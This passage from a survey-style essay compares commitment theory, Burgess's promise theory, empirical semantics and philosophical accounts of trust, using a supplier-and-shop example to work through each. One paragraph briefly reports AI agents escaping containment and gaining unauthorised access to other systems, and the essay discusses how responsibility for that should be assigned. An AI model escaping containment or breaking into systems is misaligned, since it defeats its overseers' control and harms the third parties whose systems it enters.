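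This helps with statements that are not part of any deal. Suppose that at noon the supplier's agent tells one shop it has 100 tents and tells another it has none. Anyone who sees both messages can conclude that the agent is not entitled to both claims, without knowing which it believes. Chopra and Singh's commitments are commitments to bring something about, so they would apply here only if the supplier had also undertaken, say, to pay for its errors.

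The supplier may treat its "accept" as confirming receipt of an order while the shop treats it as a commitment to deliver. In Chopra and Singh's model, the published protocol determines which reading is correct. Brandom does not assume that there is an official score to settle such disagreements, though he argues that every scorekeeper has to distinguish what a speaker is really committed to from what people take the speaker to be committed to.

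Both accounts help with the supplier that always answers "accept" and never delivers. Each "accept" adds another broken commitment to its record, even after every buyer has learned not to expect delivery. The word keeps its meaning because buyers still hold the supplier to it. Their expectation is normative in Luhmann's sense, with a named debtor, a named creditor and definite content. A shop can show that the supplier broke 100 commitments without proving that it lied, which would also require evidence of what it intended.

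On Brandom's account, however, the commitment depends on what people do. If every shop stopped complaining and began to treat this supplier's "accept" as a refusal, the commitment would eventually cease to exist.

### Promises that bind only their maker

Promise theory starts from what agents declare about themselves, not from what they owe others. Burgess proposed it in 2004 to describe programs like CFEngine, which manages large numbers of computers by having each one maintain itself. Its basic rule is that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another.

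*A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) defines a promise roughly as an apparent intention that an agent has expressed and that someone else can know about. The intention need only be apparent, so an agent that was lying or had no real plan has still made a promise. The paper uses "commitment" for an agent's private decision to pursue an intention. This is almost the opposite of a social commitment, which is public and holds regardless of what the agent has privately decided.

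In the notation of promise theory, a plus sign marks a promise to provide something and a minus sign marks a promise to accept it:

supplier —(+b₁)→ shop

shop —(−b₂)→ supplier

Here b₁ is what the supplier will provide and b₂ is what the shop will take. Although the supplier's answer is "accept", it is a plus promise because the supplier provides the tents. Burgess holds that one agent can influence another only if both agents make and keep their promises, and only as far as the promises overlap, written b₁ ∩ b₂. Suppose the supplier offers up to 100 tents on any day from Monday to Friday, and the shop can take up to 80 on any day from Wednesday to Saturday. The most they can exchange is 80 tents, on Wednesday, Thursday or Friday.

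An imposition is an attempt to make another agent accept something it has not promised to accept. Burgess compares it to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. The shop's order is an imposition unless the supplier has indicated that it takes orders. He considers impositions a poor way to get cooperation, since the receiver may not notice them and may have no reason to comply. In his view, the internet protocol TCP works by promises, since it sets up a connection before sending data, while UDP works by imposition because it sends data without that step.

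Promises can also have conditions. A supplier that gets its tents from a factory might promise the shop 100 tents if the factory sends them. Burgess regards this as incomplete until the agents have made some further promises:

supplier —(+tents | stock)→ shop

factory —(+stock)→ supplier

supplier —(−stock)→ factory

supplier —(−stock)→ shop

The vertical bar means "if". In the last line, the supplier assures the shop that it will take the factory's stock. Without that assurance, the supplier could say "if the factory sends them" and then turn the factory's lorry away. Even the complete set of promises guarantees nothing, because each agent says only that it will do its best.

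### The same order as a set of promises

In this notation, the sale of 100 tents for $9,000 takes four promises:

supplier —(+100 tents | $9,000)→ shop

shop —(−100 tents)→ supplier

shop —(+$9,000 | 100 tents)→ supplier

supplier —(−$9,000)→ shop

Each of the two plus promises depends on the other, just as the two conditional commitments did. Burgess recognises this circularity and says that one agent has to act first, unconditionally and at its own risk. He describes a contract as a collection of promises like these, which each party approves by signing.

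The two theories differ when a third party does part of the work. Suppose the supplier hires a haulier and the lorry breaks down. Under the commitment, the supplier owed the shop 100 tents by Friday and is in breach, although it had no control over the lorry. In promise theory, the supplier cannot promise what the haulier will do, so it promises delivery on condition that the haulier does its part. Burgess's scheme for a delivery through one intermediary has eight promises, even in shorthand, and the number grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. A designer could use such a list to find every point where the delivery might fail, but the shop might prefer one firm that owes it the whole result.

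They also differ over what happens when the supplier changes its mind. On Thursday it writes that the tents will not come until next month. If it had made a commitment, this would be a cancellation, and it would owe any compensation it had agreed to unless the shop released it. Bergstra and Burgess treat a later promise that conflicts with an earlier one as withdrawing the earlier one. The shop can lower its trust in the supplier and look elsewhere, but their theory includes no rule that the supplier still owes the shop anything.

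In promise theory, each agent also judges for itself whether another has kept a promise. If the tents arrive at six on Friday evening, after the dock has closed, the supplier may think it kept its promise while the shop thinks it did not. Bergstra and Burgess accept this disagreement, and reserve "kept in absolute terms" for cases where everyone who knows of the promise agrees. Brandom similarly accepts that people keep different scores. Under a commitment with compensation, the firms need a single answer, because it determines whether the supplier has to pay.

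A promise can exist without a commitment. Bergstra and Burgess define a promise as an intention that has reached someone else, even through a leak. If a supplier's employee shows a shop an internal memo that reads "send them 100 tents on Friday", the supplier has made a promise but no commitment to the shop, because it never told the shop anything. The memo might still be a better guide to Friday's delivery than a formal "accept".

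### Predicting what a debtor will do

A supplier's commitment specifies what it owes the buyer, which may differ from what it will do. Suppose two suppliers answer "accept" to identical terms, but one delivers 95% of its orders and the other delivers 60%. If a missed delivery costs the buyer $1,000, the expected loss per order is $50 with the first supplier and $400 with the second. The buyer can't learn this difference from the commitments alone. Some critics also find commitment models too static to describe how agents' use of messages changes.

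Compensation can make the difference matter less. If both suppliers were certain to pay $1,000 for each missed delivery, the shop could order from either without estimating how reliable it was. But if the second supplier pays compensation only half the time, the shop's expected loss is still $200, and it has to predict payments as well as deliveries. A deposit with the marketplace would help, because the shop would then depend on the marketplace, not the supplier, to pay.

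Promises are meant to help with prediction, and Burgess treats trust as an expectation that an agent will keep its promises. Bergstra and Burgess argue that promises reduce uncertainty better than obligations do, because a promise comes from the agent that controls the outcome. Suppose three shops each insist that a supplier must send them 100 tents, but the supplier has only 100. The shops cannot see that their demands conflict, but the supplier can, and it can promise the tents to just one of them.

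This is a good reason to ask the supplier what it will do, but not to believe the answer. Burgess acknowledges that agents over-promise, sometimes deliberately, and gives the example of promising 10 parking spaces to 20 cars. Even a sincere promise helps a shop only if the shop has some reason to think this supplier does what it says it will.

### Why a broken promise might be wrong

Bergstra and Burgess reject what they call obligationism, the view that a promise has a unique power to create an obligation and consists only of that obligation. They accept that promises can create obligations, as when a witness promises a court to tell the truth, but they think we can explain most promises without obligations. They point out that people make promises about the past, such as "I promise that I fed the cat", which leave nothing to be done. They also argue that deceptive promises show a promise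 need not involve an obligation.

The argument from deception is weak because a supplier that never meant to deliver can still owe the tents, just as a bidder who never meant to pay owes the price. The example of the cat is better, though on Brandom's account a speaker is responsible for defending even a claim about the past.

Bergstra and Burgess examine how a broken promise affects trust and set aside whether breaking it is wrong. Wrongdoing and loss of trust don't always occur together. Suppose a supplier takes a shop's $9,000, sends nothing and leaves the market for good. The supplier will never need anyone's trust again, and the shop's owner may have had little trust in it to begin with, but the owner would still say that the supplier had wronged the shop and owed it the money. A supplier whose warehouse floods every spring may lose its customers' trust without treating any of them badly.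 The philosopher Katherine Hawley bases her account of trust on commitment, partly to explain why people feel let down and not merely surprised when their trust is broken.

Bergstra and Burgess also say that computers cannot feel ethical responsibility, so it makes little sense to describe them in terms of obligations. But a debt does not depend on feelings. The firm that runs the supplier's agent can owe the tents, and a court can make the firm pay.

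Their account of deception has a related difficulty. They define deception as a promise combined with a hidden decision that conflicts with it, and a buyer cannot observe that decision. Burgess's newer definition of intent, as a persistent bias in behaviour, would make it observable. A supplier that has accepted 100 orders and delivered none has a strong bias against delivering, so its promises conflict with its intent. But a supplier whose stock list is always wrong could have the same record, and under this definition it would be a deceiver even though it meant to deliver every time.

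### Whether the receiver is to blame

Because agents are autonomous, Burgess argues, the one that receives a promise has the final power over the outcome. It can refuse what it is offered, use it differently or get it elsewhere. This conclusion, which he calls the "Downstream Principle", is controversial. He writes that if a supplier fails to deliver, the buyer "only has its own policy to blame".

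The shop controls whether it relies on the supplier, but not whether the supplier loads the lorry. Burgess's definition of causal responsibility concerns the first kind of control, since it refers to an agent's freedom to get a service from someone else. He treats moral responsibility separately, as a judgement people make through norms and law. On that reading, the Downstream Principle is sensible advice to plan for failure, but it does not imply that the shop should bear the loss.

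There may be practical reasons to make the supplier bear the loss. Suppose 20 shops order tents from a supplier with an unreliable stock list. Each shop could protect itself with a $200 backup order, or $4,000 in total. The supplier could prevent the failures by spending $50 to count its tents. If the shops always bear the loss, the supplier's only reason to count is that it might lose customers. If it has to compensate the shops, it has a direct reason to spend the $50.

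In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) applied the principle to AI agents after reports that some had escaped their containment and gained unauthorised access to other systems. In his model, an agent sends a task to a language model, receives a recommendation, and uses other programs to carry it out. Suppose a shop's agent needs 100 tents and the language model recommends ordering 1,000. If the agent orders 1,000, Burgess holds the agent responsible, because it could have rejected the recommendation.

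This helps identify everyone who could have stopped the order, but not who should pay for 900 unwanted tents. Burgess says in one place that the agent has ultimate responsibility for protecting its user from harm, and in another that the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. He also says that the user has final responsibility for choosing the service. He allows that providers remain responsible for serious bugs, that negligence could shift the blame, and that the answer will often be a compromise. These concessions are reasonable, but they bring back the idea of obligation, because a court cannot find a provider negligent without deciding what the provider ought to have done.

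The principle fits least well when an agent harms someone who never dealt with it. Burgess says that an AI agent is responsible for cleaning up any mess involving third parties. But in his paper on cooperation, he describes everyone as downstream of agents that break the norms, and responsible for protecting themselves. A company whose systems an AI agent broke into might have prevented the attack with better security. Unlike the shop, though, the company never chose to rely on the agent, so nobody can say it accepted the risk.

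## Meaning as expected consequences

A buyer planning a shop's stock wants to know not only what a supplier owes or has promised, but also what usually happens after the supplier answers "accept". In the theory called empirical semantics, these usual consequences are the meaning of the answer.

Rovatsos, Nickles and Weiss (2003) proposed the theory for open systems, because they doubted that definitions based on mental states or commitments would help anyone predict what agents there would do. Philosophers of language distinguish what people do in saying something, such as making a request, from what they bring about by saying it, such as getting it met. *Interaction is Meaning* defines the first entirely in terms of the second. The consequences are those an observer has learned to expect, so two shops with different records can give the same word different meanings.

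### Counting what follows a message

An observer estimates the consequences of a message from a record of past exchanges. Let w be the exchange so far and w′ a way it might continue. Then

P(w′ | w) = (exchanges that began with w and continued with w′) ÷ (exchanges that began with w).

Suppose a shop has received "accept" in reply to 80 orders. The goods came on time for 72 of those orders, late for 6 and not at all for 2. For this shop, "accept" means a 90% chance of punctual delivery, a 7.5% chance of late delivery and a 2.5% chance of none.

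The shop can also limit the count to exchanges that took place under similar conditions. If five of the 80 answers came during a port strike, and one of the five led to punctual delivery, then "accept" during a strike means a 20% chance of punctual delivery. Five cases give only a rough estimate, and each added condition leaves fewer cases.

Nickles and colleagues store such estimates in an expectation network. In its simplest form, the network is a tree in which each node is an event and each link gives the probability that one event will follow another. The path leading to a message is its context, and the part of the tree below the message is its meaning. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the whole sequence, so a new order from this shop has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of leading to an "accept" and then punctual delivery. When an event happens, the observer sets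 its probability to 1 and updates the rest of the tree. Without evidence, the observer treats every possible event as equally likely.

The exact sequence of events in a long exchange may never have occurred before. Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiß, in *Empiric-rational Semantics of Agent Communication*, therefore use a prediction suffix tree, which finds the longest run of recent events that it has stored, up to a limit of L events. If a shop complains about an invoice, places an order and gets "accept", and that sequence isn't in the record, the method can predict from what followed an order and an "accept" alone. A small L keeps the model manageable but misses patterns that span many events. If each order involves three events, a supplier that defaults on every tenth order will seem to fail at random unless L is close to 30.

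### Giving weight to stated goals

Counting alone leaves out what agents say they will do. A supplier that writes "we will deliver on Friday" gives the shop some reason to expect tents that day, even if the supplier has never written this before. Nickles and colleagues therefore assume that agents act towards their stated goals for a time. They call this period the sphere of communication, and they call the actions an observer can expect during it the message's rational hull.

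The goals need not be sincere. Nickles and colleagues (2007) argue that even an insincere agent has reason to act for a while as if it were sincere, since its messages achieve little unless others act on them. For example, a supplier that pretends to be short of tents to get a higher price has to keep claiming a shortage when the shop asks again. The sphere of communication ends when the agent contradicts itself or stops trying to reach the goal.

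In the formal version, the observer scores each of the agent's possible actions from 0 to 1 for how well it supports the stated goal, then averages this score with the action's probability based on the agent's record. Suppose a supplier has delivered 60% of the time after accepting, and its stated goal is to deliver. Delivery scores 1, so the observer raises the probability of delivery from 60% to (0.6 + 1)/2 = 80%.

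Equal weighting is hard to defend when an agent has a bad record. It would assign a 50% chance of delivery to a supplier that had never delivered after "accept". If the supplier then repeated its promise, a second round of averaging would raise that estimate to 75%. A shorter sphere of communication would limit the overestimate, but for simplicity the formal version makes the sphere last for the whole interaction.

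Nickles and colleagues propose replacing social commitments with these revisable probabilities. A shop that used them would expect less of a supplier after each failure, whereas a commitment stays the same no matter how often the agent that made it breaks it.

### How one answer changes the next request

Each exchange adds to the record, so an agent that responds to a message also changes what the message will mean in future. Rovatsos and colleagues illustrate this with a protocol in which one agent makes a request and the other either complies or doesn't reply. Agents have met 30 of the last 100 requests. A supplier now receives a request to deliver 100 tents, which would reduce its utility by 10 points.

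To measure how unreliable a message is, they multiply two numbers. The expectation entropy is −Σ P log₂ P, summed over all the ways the exchange might continue. It is 0 bits if the outcome is certain and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. Here it is

−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.881 bits.

The utility deviation measures how much is at stake. The supplier's expected utility is 0.3 × (−10) = −3, which is 7 points above the result if it delivers and 3 points below the result if it does nothing. The deviation is

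√((7² + 3²)/2) = √29 ≈ 5.39.

The product of the two is about 4.75. Whatever the supplier does next will change it slightly:

| Record | Expectation entropy | Utility deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 requests met | 0.881 | 5.39 | 4.75 |
| The supplier meets the next one (31 of 101) | 0.890 | 5.36 | 4.77 |
| The supplier ignores it (30 of 101) | 0.878 | 5.40 | 4.74 |

Ignoring the request makes the outcome of requests more predictable, because most of them already go unanswered. Low entropy is therefore not a sign of cooperation, since it would be zero in a market where nobody ever answered a request. Rovatsos and colleagues advise the supplier to accept the cost of delivering only if it is very likely to make requests itself soon, because a single delivery does little to improve the response it can expect.

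The published deviation of 5.39 comes from averaging the two squared deviations equally, although one outcome is more than twice as likely as the other. The usual standard deviation weights the squared deviations by their probabilities, which gives √(0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 9) = √21 ≈ 4.58. The formula as printed has no divisor and would give √58 ≈ 7.62.

Rovatsos and colleagues conclude that ignoring a request makes the next one riskier, because the deviation rises from 5.39 to 5.40. With the weighted formula, ignoring the request lowers the deviation from 4.58 to 4.57, while meeting it raises the deviation to 4.61.

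### Breaking an "accept"

In the second protocol, the supplier answers "accept" or "reject". If it accepts, the buyer confirms, and the supplier then delivers nine times out of ten. Of 100 past requests, 27 therefore led to a delivery, 3 to a broken acceptance and 70 to a refusal. Calculated as before, the products are:

| What the supplier does next | "Request" | "Accept" |
|---|---|---|
| (Before it acts) | 4.86 | 3.00 |
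| Rejects the request | 4.84 | 3.00 |
| Accepts and delivers | 4.89 | 2.95 |
| Accepts and does not deliver | 5.05 | 3.45 |

A refusal adds to the 70 earlier refusals and doesn't change the record of acceptances, so other agents can rely on "accept" as much as before. If an agent accepts and then fails to deliver, the failure rate among acceptances rises from 10% to 13%, because there were only 30 earlier acceptances. The damage is large because "accept" was reliable and agents had used it fairly rarely. With 3,000 acceptances, one more failure would barely change the rate.

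The shop gets no tents in either case. But the supplier can refuse an order without making "accept" less useful to everyone, including itself. Rovatsos and colleagues see this as the advantage of the second protocol over the first, in which the supplier could decline only by staying silent.

Rovatsos and colleagues argue that messages closer to the final outcome tend to carry more risk, since the deviation is 6.40 for "accept" and 4.76 for "request". Weighting by probability reverses the order, giving 3.00 for "accept" and 4.44 for "request". Even with this weighting, breaking an acceptance does more harm than refusing, because it raises the weighted product for "accept" from 1.41 to 1.86, while a refusal leaves it unchanged.

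A third protocol also lets the supplier make a counter-offer, such as delivering 50 tents if the buyer pays a bonus. Past suppliers accepted 30% of requests, answered 20% with a counter-offer and rejected the rest. Because an exchange can end in more ways, a request becomes less predictable. Rovatsos and colleagues give its product as 14.41, although the probabilities they print yield only about 8.6 by the method used for the other protocols. They suggest two opening messages, one for requests that invite a counter-offer and one for those that don't.

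When the buyer accepts a counter-offer, the supplier delivers 90% of the time, and the buyer then keeps its side of the deal 77% of the time. Rovatsos and colleagues found that a buyer who cheats after delivery damages the expectations more than a supplier who never delivers. They conclude that a good protocol should leave both sides free at the start but become highly predictable by the time either has much to lose.

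They also define conflict as a gap between how the agents thought an exchange would change their expectations and how it actually does. By this definition, the first use of a new message, such as a supplier's code K7, causes no conflict, however confusing it is, because nobody yet expects anything in particular to follow it.

### The link-trading simulation

Nickles and colleagues tested expectation networks in a simulation where each agent owns a website. The agents privately rate one another's sites and publish ratings by putting weights on their links. They want their own sites to be popular and their opinions to spread, so they bargain over links, but they can break the agreements they make. On average, agents do better by leaving out links to sites they dislike than by publishing honest bad ratings.

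In one eight-step exchange, agent 1 asked agent 2 for a link with a weight of 3. Agent 2 refused and asked for a link with a weight of 4 in return. Agent 1 added that link and repeated its request, and agent 2 complied. In the last two steps, agent 1 repeated the request and agent 2 complied again.

Nickles and colleagues built networks from the first part of this record and calculated the probability that each assigned to the last fifth. A purely statistical network needed about 75% of the record before it began to predict that agent 2 would comply, and by then agent 2 had just done so for the first time. A network that also used stated goals needed only about 50%. At that point, agent 1 had just added the link that agent 2 wanted. Agent 2 had not yet complied, but its counter-offer had suggested what would make it do so.

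Another run had 236 actions. The networks could not predict the last fifth, about 47 actions, until they had at least 80% of the record, which by then had started to include the actions they were meant to predict. They were much better at predicting whether an agent would take the physical action that another wanted. This is an easier test, since Nickles and colleagues used the highest probability that the network gave to the action at any point. Predicting physical actions is also closer to what a shop needs, because a buyer can plan for 100 tents without foreseeing every message that comes before them.

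But when agents tried to cheat, or failed to carry out their proposals for some other reason, the network that used stated goals made unstable predictions, while the purely statistical one did fairly well. Nickles and colleagues suspected that the first network gave too much weight to what agents said, though they could not confirm this because the record was too long to check by hand. Their explanation fits the formula, which assigns a 50% chance of delivery to a supplier that has never delivered. An observer could instead learn from each agent's record how much weight to give its statements.

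These tests show little about how the method would work among agents unfamiliar with each other. All the agents began with the same set of negotiating patterns, so their messages had more in common than messages between rival firms' programs might have. Nickles and colleagues wanted to try much longer records in unstable settings, and they limited their conclusions to artificial agents.

### Lies, norms and information

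Grice objected that some of what people learn to expect after a word is not part of its meaning. Nickles and colleagues partly answer this by separating the goal that a message states, which they call its projection, from everything else that follows the message. For example, the projection of "accept" is a delivery, and it doesn't include the mistake in the invoice that tends to follow. They note that projections are closer to what linguists mean by "semantics".

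But someone has to work out which goal a message states. Nickles and colleagues leave this task out of their formal model. In the link-trading simulation, the designers did it in advance by translating each type of message into a projection, so "accept" already stood for doing what the other agent had asked. The networks could learn how often agents kept their word, but they did not have to learn what "accept" referred to. What counts as doing the requested action can still be learned, because the theory takes the meaning of a phrase like "pay the money" from how agents have treated it so far.

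It is also hard to tell a lie from a misunderstanding under this theory. If a supplier answers "accept" and no tents arrive, it may have meant to deceive the shop or only to confirm that it had received the order. The record up to that point is the same in both cases. Nickles and colleagues say that they do not consider misunderstanding.

An expectation network could still help if the shop asked what had gone wrong. A supplier that had misunderstood would probably use a different word next time, while one that had lied would be more likely to send "accept" to another shop and fail again. These would be separate branches of the tree. But a careful liar could apologise for the misunderstanding and then move on to a shop that couldn't see the first one's record.

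If "accept" meant only what followed it from a particular supplier, a supplier that always said it and never delivered would seem to be telling the truth. Rovatsos and colleagues avoid this by holding that the meaning of a message should apply to any agent that uses it. Otherwise, they say, the message would be only a signal that triggers certain reactions in certain agents. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 acceptances in a market led to delivery, but this supplier delivered after none of its 20. The word still means a 90% chance of delivery in that market, so the shop can say that the supplier is misusing it without knowing the supplier's intentions. If the other suppliers began to cheat too, the word would come to mean a lower chance of delivery, and the last supplier to start cheating would be misusing it less than the first.

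The shop also has to decide which suppliers' records to combine. Suppose half the suppliers use "accept" for a firm deal and deliver 95% of the time, while the other half use it only to confirm that they received the order and deliver 50% of the time. If the shop averages both groups together, "accept" means a 72.5% chance of delivery, which is wrong for every supplier.

An observer cannot distinguish a norm from a habit by frequency alone. Suppliers might deliver within three days 90% of the time and use brown boxes 90% of the time, but a shop would insist only on the delivery time. The observer could find the difference by looking at what happens next, since late deliveries lead to complaints and white boxes do not.

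Later papers by these authors deal with norms more directly. *Expectation-oriented modeling*, by Nickles and colleagues, leaves agents free at first and restricts them only if this proves necessary while the system is running. Fischer and Rovatsos (2005), in *An empirical semantics approach to reasoning about communication*, start with the protocol that agents are supposed to follow and adjust it to how they actually use it. Nickles (2007), in *Towards a Logic of Graded Normativity and Norm Adherence*, treats expectations as either predictive or normative. His "soft norms" automatically weaken when agents contradict them, and he also measures how far behaviour departs from a norm.

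A norm that weakens whenever an agent breaks it is partly a prediction. A supplier that defaulted often enough could lower the standard that shops hold it to, though more slowly than if the shops relied on its record alone. Real norms do lose their force, but people no longer objecting to breaches is a better sign of this than the breaches themselves. An observer tracking the norm could therefore give more weight to what creditors do than to what debtors do.

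Statements of fact are a further difficulty, because Nickles and colleagues treat every message as a request. On their account, someone who says a window is closed is asking the hearer to act from then on as if it were. This partly explains why people make statements, since a supplier that says it has 100 tents in stock usually wants the shop to act on that information.

But a request and a statement can fail in different ways. Suppose the supplier's warehouse is empty, but the shop believes the supplier and stops looking for tents. The request has succeeded, since the shop is acting as if there were 100 tents, but the statement is false. An expectation network would reflect the problem later, when no tents came. If the shop never ordered any, nothing in the exchange would show that the statement was false.

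Rovatsos and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their theory neglects norms and the exchange of information. They replied that it can serve as a "greatest common denominator" when agents have no other reliable shared knowledge of what messages mean. When agents do have such knowledge, they can use the theory on top of it. For example, a shop that knows from the market's rules that "accept" creates a debt can use its records to estimate whether the supplier will pay it. The reply is sensible, but it makes empirical semantics a supplement to other accounts of meaning wherever those are available.

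### Learning to predict other agents

Newer systems use neural networks to learn what to expect, so they can draw on exchanges that are similar but not identical to the current one. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes an agent that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide in each round whether to cooperate. The agent first trains a model on 200,000 recorded games between random players. Before it moves, it uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and compare its options. It later retrains the model on both the old games and its own, so its choices change the record it learns from, as in the 2003 theory.

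In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied a problem much like the shop's. They wanted to predict whether an unfamiliar AI agent would accept an offer, without seeing its instructions, its code or the language model behind it. They trained their predictor on games between 13 language models, then tested it on 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition. In some games the agents divided a sum of money, and in others a buyer and a seller haggled over a price.

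The predictor combined the offers made so far with the text of the conversation. A small language model also read the conversation and predicted the agent's decision. The researchers discarded this prediction and gave the predictor the numbers the model had computed internally while making it. They also gave the predictor up to 16 earlier games by the same agent.

They scored the results by AUC, which is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5. In the games about dividing money, one version of the predictor scored 0.67 with no earlier games by the agent and 0.83 with 16. In the price negotiations, another version started at 0.81 and reached only 0.85. The agent's own record therefore made a large difference in the games about dividing money, but what the predictor had learned from other agents was nearly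 enough in the price negotiations.

A shop faces the same choice between pooling suppliers and treating each one separately. Shapira and colleagues let the predictor do both by marking which decisions came from the same agent. When they removed this marker, one version's score fell from 0.83 to 0.78 in the games about dividing money, but only from 0.83 to 0.82 in the price negotiations.

A larger language model that read the same earlier games and predicted the decision directly did less well. With 16 games, it scored six or seven points lower than the best predictor in both kinds of game. Shapira and colleagues think this is partly because the model had no easy way to combine a few games by one agent with a large set of games by others.

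These are good results for agents whose workings the predictor never saw, but all 91 agents used language models from the same family, and the method needs a suitable population to learn from. The predictor can estimate whether a supplier will answer "accept", but the experiment did not test whether the supplier would then keep its word, because an acceptance ended the game.

An agent can also do well against others without predicting them accurately. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs and next moves the researchers could calculate exactly. After training on examples of good moves, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, won more often against the kind of program it had trained on, but its forecasts of its opponents' next moves were still worse than always saying 50%. A shop could likewise profit from a habit of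 never ordering on Fridays without predicting any supplier accurately.

Xie and colleagues then trained versions of the model to forecast opponents' moves directly. One version predicted them very well when told what kind of program it faced, but its error more than quadrupled when it had to infer this from the history. They found a similar gap in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When they supplied the opponent's true beliefs, GPT-5.4 made the best choice 96% of the time, up from 67%. When it had to estimate those beliefs from the history, its estimates were worse than a constant guess of 50%, and making them did not reliably improve its forecasts.

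This lends some support to empirical semantics, since an observer that is bad at inferring beliefs may do better to predict behaviour directly. But it also shows that knowledge of another agent's beliefs is valuable when someone can supply it, so expectations drawn from a record cannot fully replace it.

Predictions also get worse the further ahead they reach. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models on the strategy game Diplomacy. The models lost much of their accuracy when they had to anticipate the other players' moves as well as the effects of their own. After five steps, most almost never predicted the state of the board exactly. A shop can avoid some of this error by revising its forecast after each message, as an expectation network does, but it has to decide whether to place a backup order before it knows how the exchange will end.

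## Trust and mere reliance

A shop that decides not to place a backup order is relying on its supplier, but it may not trust the supplier. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's words, but they disagree about what the factor is. If the factor has to do with motives, a shop may never have good reason to trust an agent whose internal states are unknown.

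### What the accounts require

In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a level of subjective probability, with no extra factor to distinguish it from mere reliance. One agent trusts another if it thinks the other is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, to make cooperation worth considering. It has to judge this before it can check what the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* classes this as a risk-assessment view, on which the trusted agent's reasons for acting do not matter as long as it acts. To trust a supplier in this sense, a shop only has to estimate the chance of delivery.

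The political scientist Russell Hardin thought the reasons did matter. On his account, I trust you if I think it is in your interest to look after mine, usually because you want our relationship to continue. The shop would therefore have to know something about the supplier's incentives, such as how much the supplier hopes to earn from future orders. Critics reply that Hardin described reliability, not trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He serves most of their interests to keep the relationship going, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

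Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argued that to trust people is to depend on their goodwill. She imagined customers who have nowhere else to go and so keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. They might rely on guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react to failure: "The trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed."

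In Richard Holton's view, trusting someone means taking a "participant stance" toward them, which involves treating them as a person who is responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. The truster needs no particular belief about the other's motives, but must be able to feel betrayed. On this view, a shop's purchasing program that has no feelings cannot trust any supplier, however much it knows about them.

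Hawley's 2014 account defines trust in terms of commitments rather than feelings. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses her example of a person who relies on a colleague's leftover lunch. If the colleague eats everything one day, the person may go hungry but has no reason to feel betrayed, because the colleague never committed to sharing.

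Hawley's idea of commitment is broader than the public, stated kind that Chopra and Singh describe. Commitments can be implicit, unwelcome or part of a role, and we can trust someone to meet a commitment owed to somebody else. For example, a mother can trust her daughter's friend to keep his promise to drive the daughter home. Similarly, a shop can trust a haulier that has promised a supplier to carry its tents.

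The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who wrote about software agents as well as people, objected to reducing trust to a probability. They analysed it as a set of beliefs, chiefly that the other agent is able and willing to do what the truster needs. The strength of these beliefs determines the degree of trust, which the truster weighs against the risk before deciding whether to rely on the other agent. Two suppliers might each have a 20% chance of failing to deliver, one because its stock list is unreliable and the other because it drops small orders when a bigger customer calls. A bonus for punctual delivery might help with the second supplier but would do little for the first.

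Luhmann was more interested in what trust does. A shopkeeper cannot foresee every way an order might go wrong, and trust lets her act as if most of them will not happen. She must recognise that she is taking a risk, but she does not need to know the supplier's motives. In her later lecture *Trust*, Baier notes that for Luhmann trust always involves assessing and accepting risk. Luhmann used "confidence" for cases where people never consider an alternative, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon.

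### Three cases

Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours are said to have set their clocks by it. They relied on him, but they would have had little reason to complain if he had slept in one day.

Holton used a confidence trickster as a counterexample to Baier. Suppose the trickster orders $9,000 worth of tents, pays with a forged cheque for $12,000 and asks the supplier to send back the difference. The fraud works only if the supplier is honest enough to do so. The trickster relies on the supplier's goodwill, but few people would say he trusts the supplier.

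Finally, imagine a supplier's agent that has delivered all of its first 500 orders and has just accepted another. Its owner let auditors examine it, but they could not find out why it delivers.

| Account | Kant's neighbours | The trickster | The unexplained supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetta | Trust | Trust | Trust |
| Hardin | Reliance | Trust, if the victim hopes for more orders | Depends on what the shop believes about its incentives |
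| Baier | Reliance | Trust, if relying on goodwill is enough | Depends on whether the shop counts on its goodwill |
| Holton | Reliance | Reliance | Trust, if the shop is ready to feel betrayed |
| Hawley | Reliance | Depends on whether fraud cancels the commitment | Trust |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | Trust | Trust | Trust, if the shop infers that it is willing |
| Luhmann | Trust, if they considered another clock | Trust | Trust, if the shop sees the risk |

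Kant's neighbours are a problem only for those who want to distinguish trust from reliance. Hardin denies that they trusted Kant, because trusting him would have required them to think that he had "their interests at heart in deciding to take his walk" (quoted in Faulkner 2017, *The Problem of Trust*).

The trickster is harder to exclude. Baier contrasted trust with the way blackmailers and advertisers depend on other people's reactions, but her account of trust as reliance on goodwill still fits him. Zac Cogley proposed that a truster must also believe that the other person *owes* them goodwill, which would exclude the trickster because he knows that nobody owes him any. Hawley faces a similar difficulty. If the supplier writes "we will refund the $3,000", the trickster can rely on it to keep its promise. Hawley would have to say either that a promise obtained by fraud creates no commitment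 or that the trickster trusts his victim.

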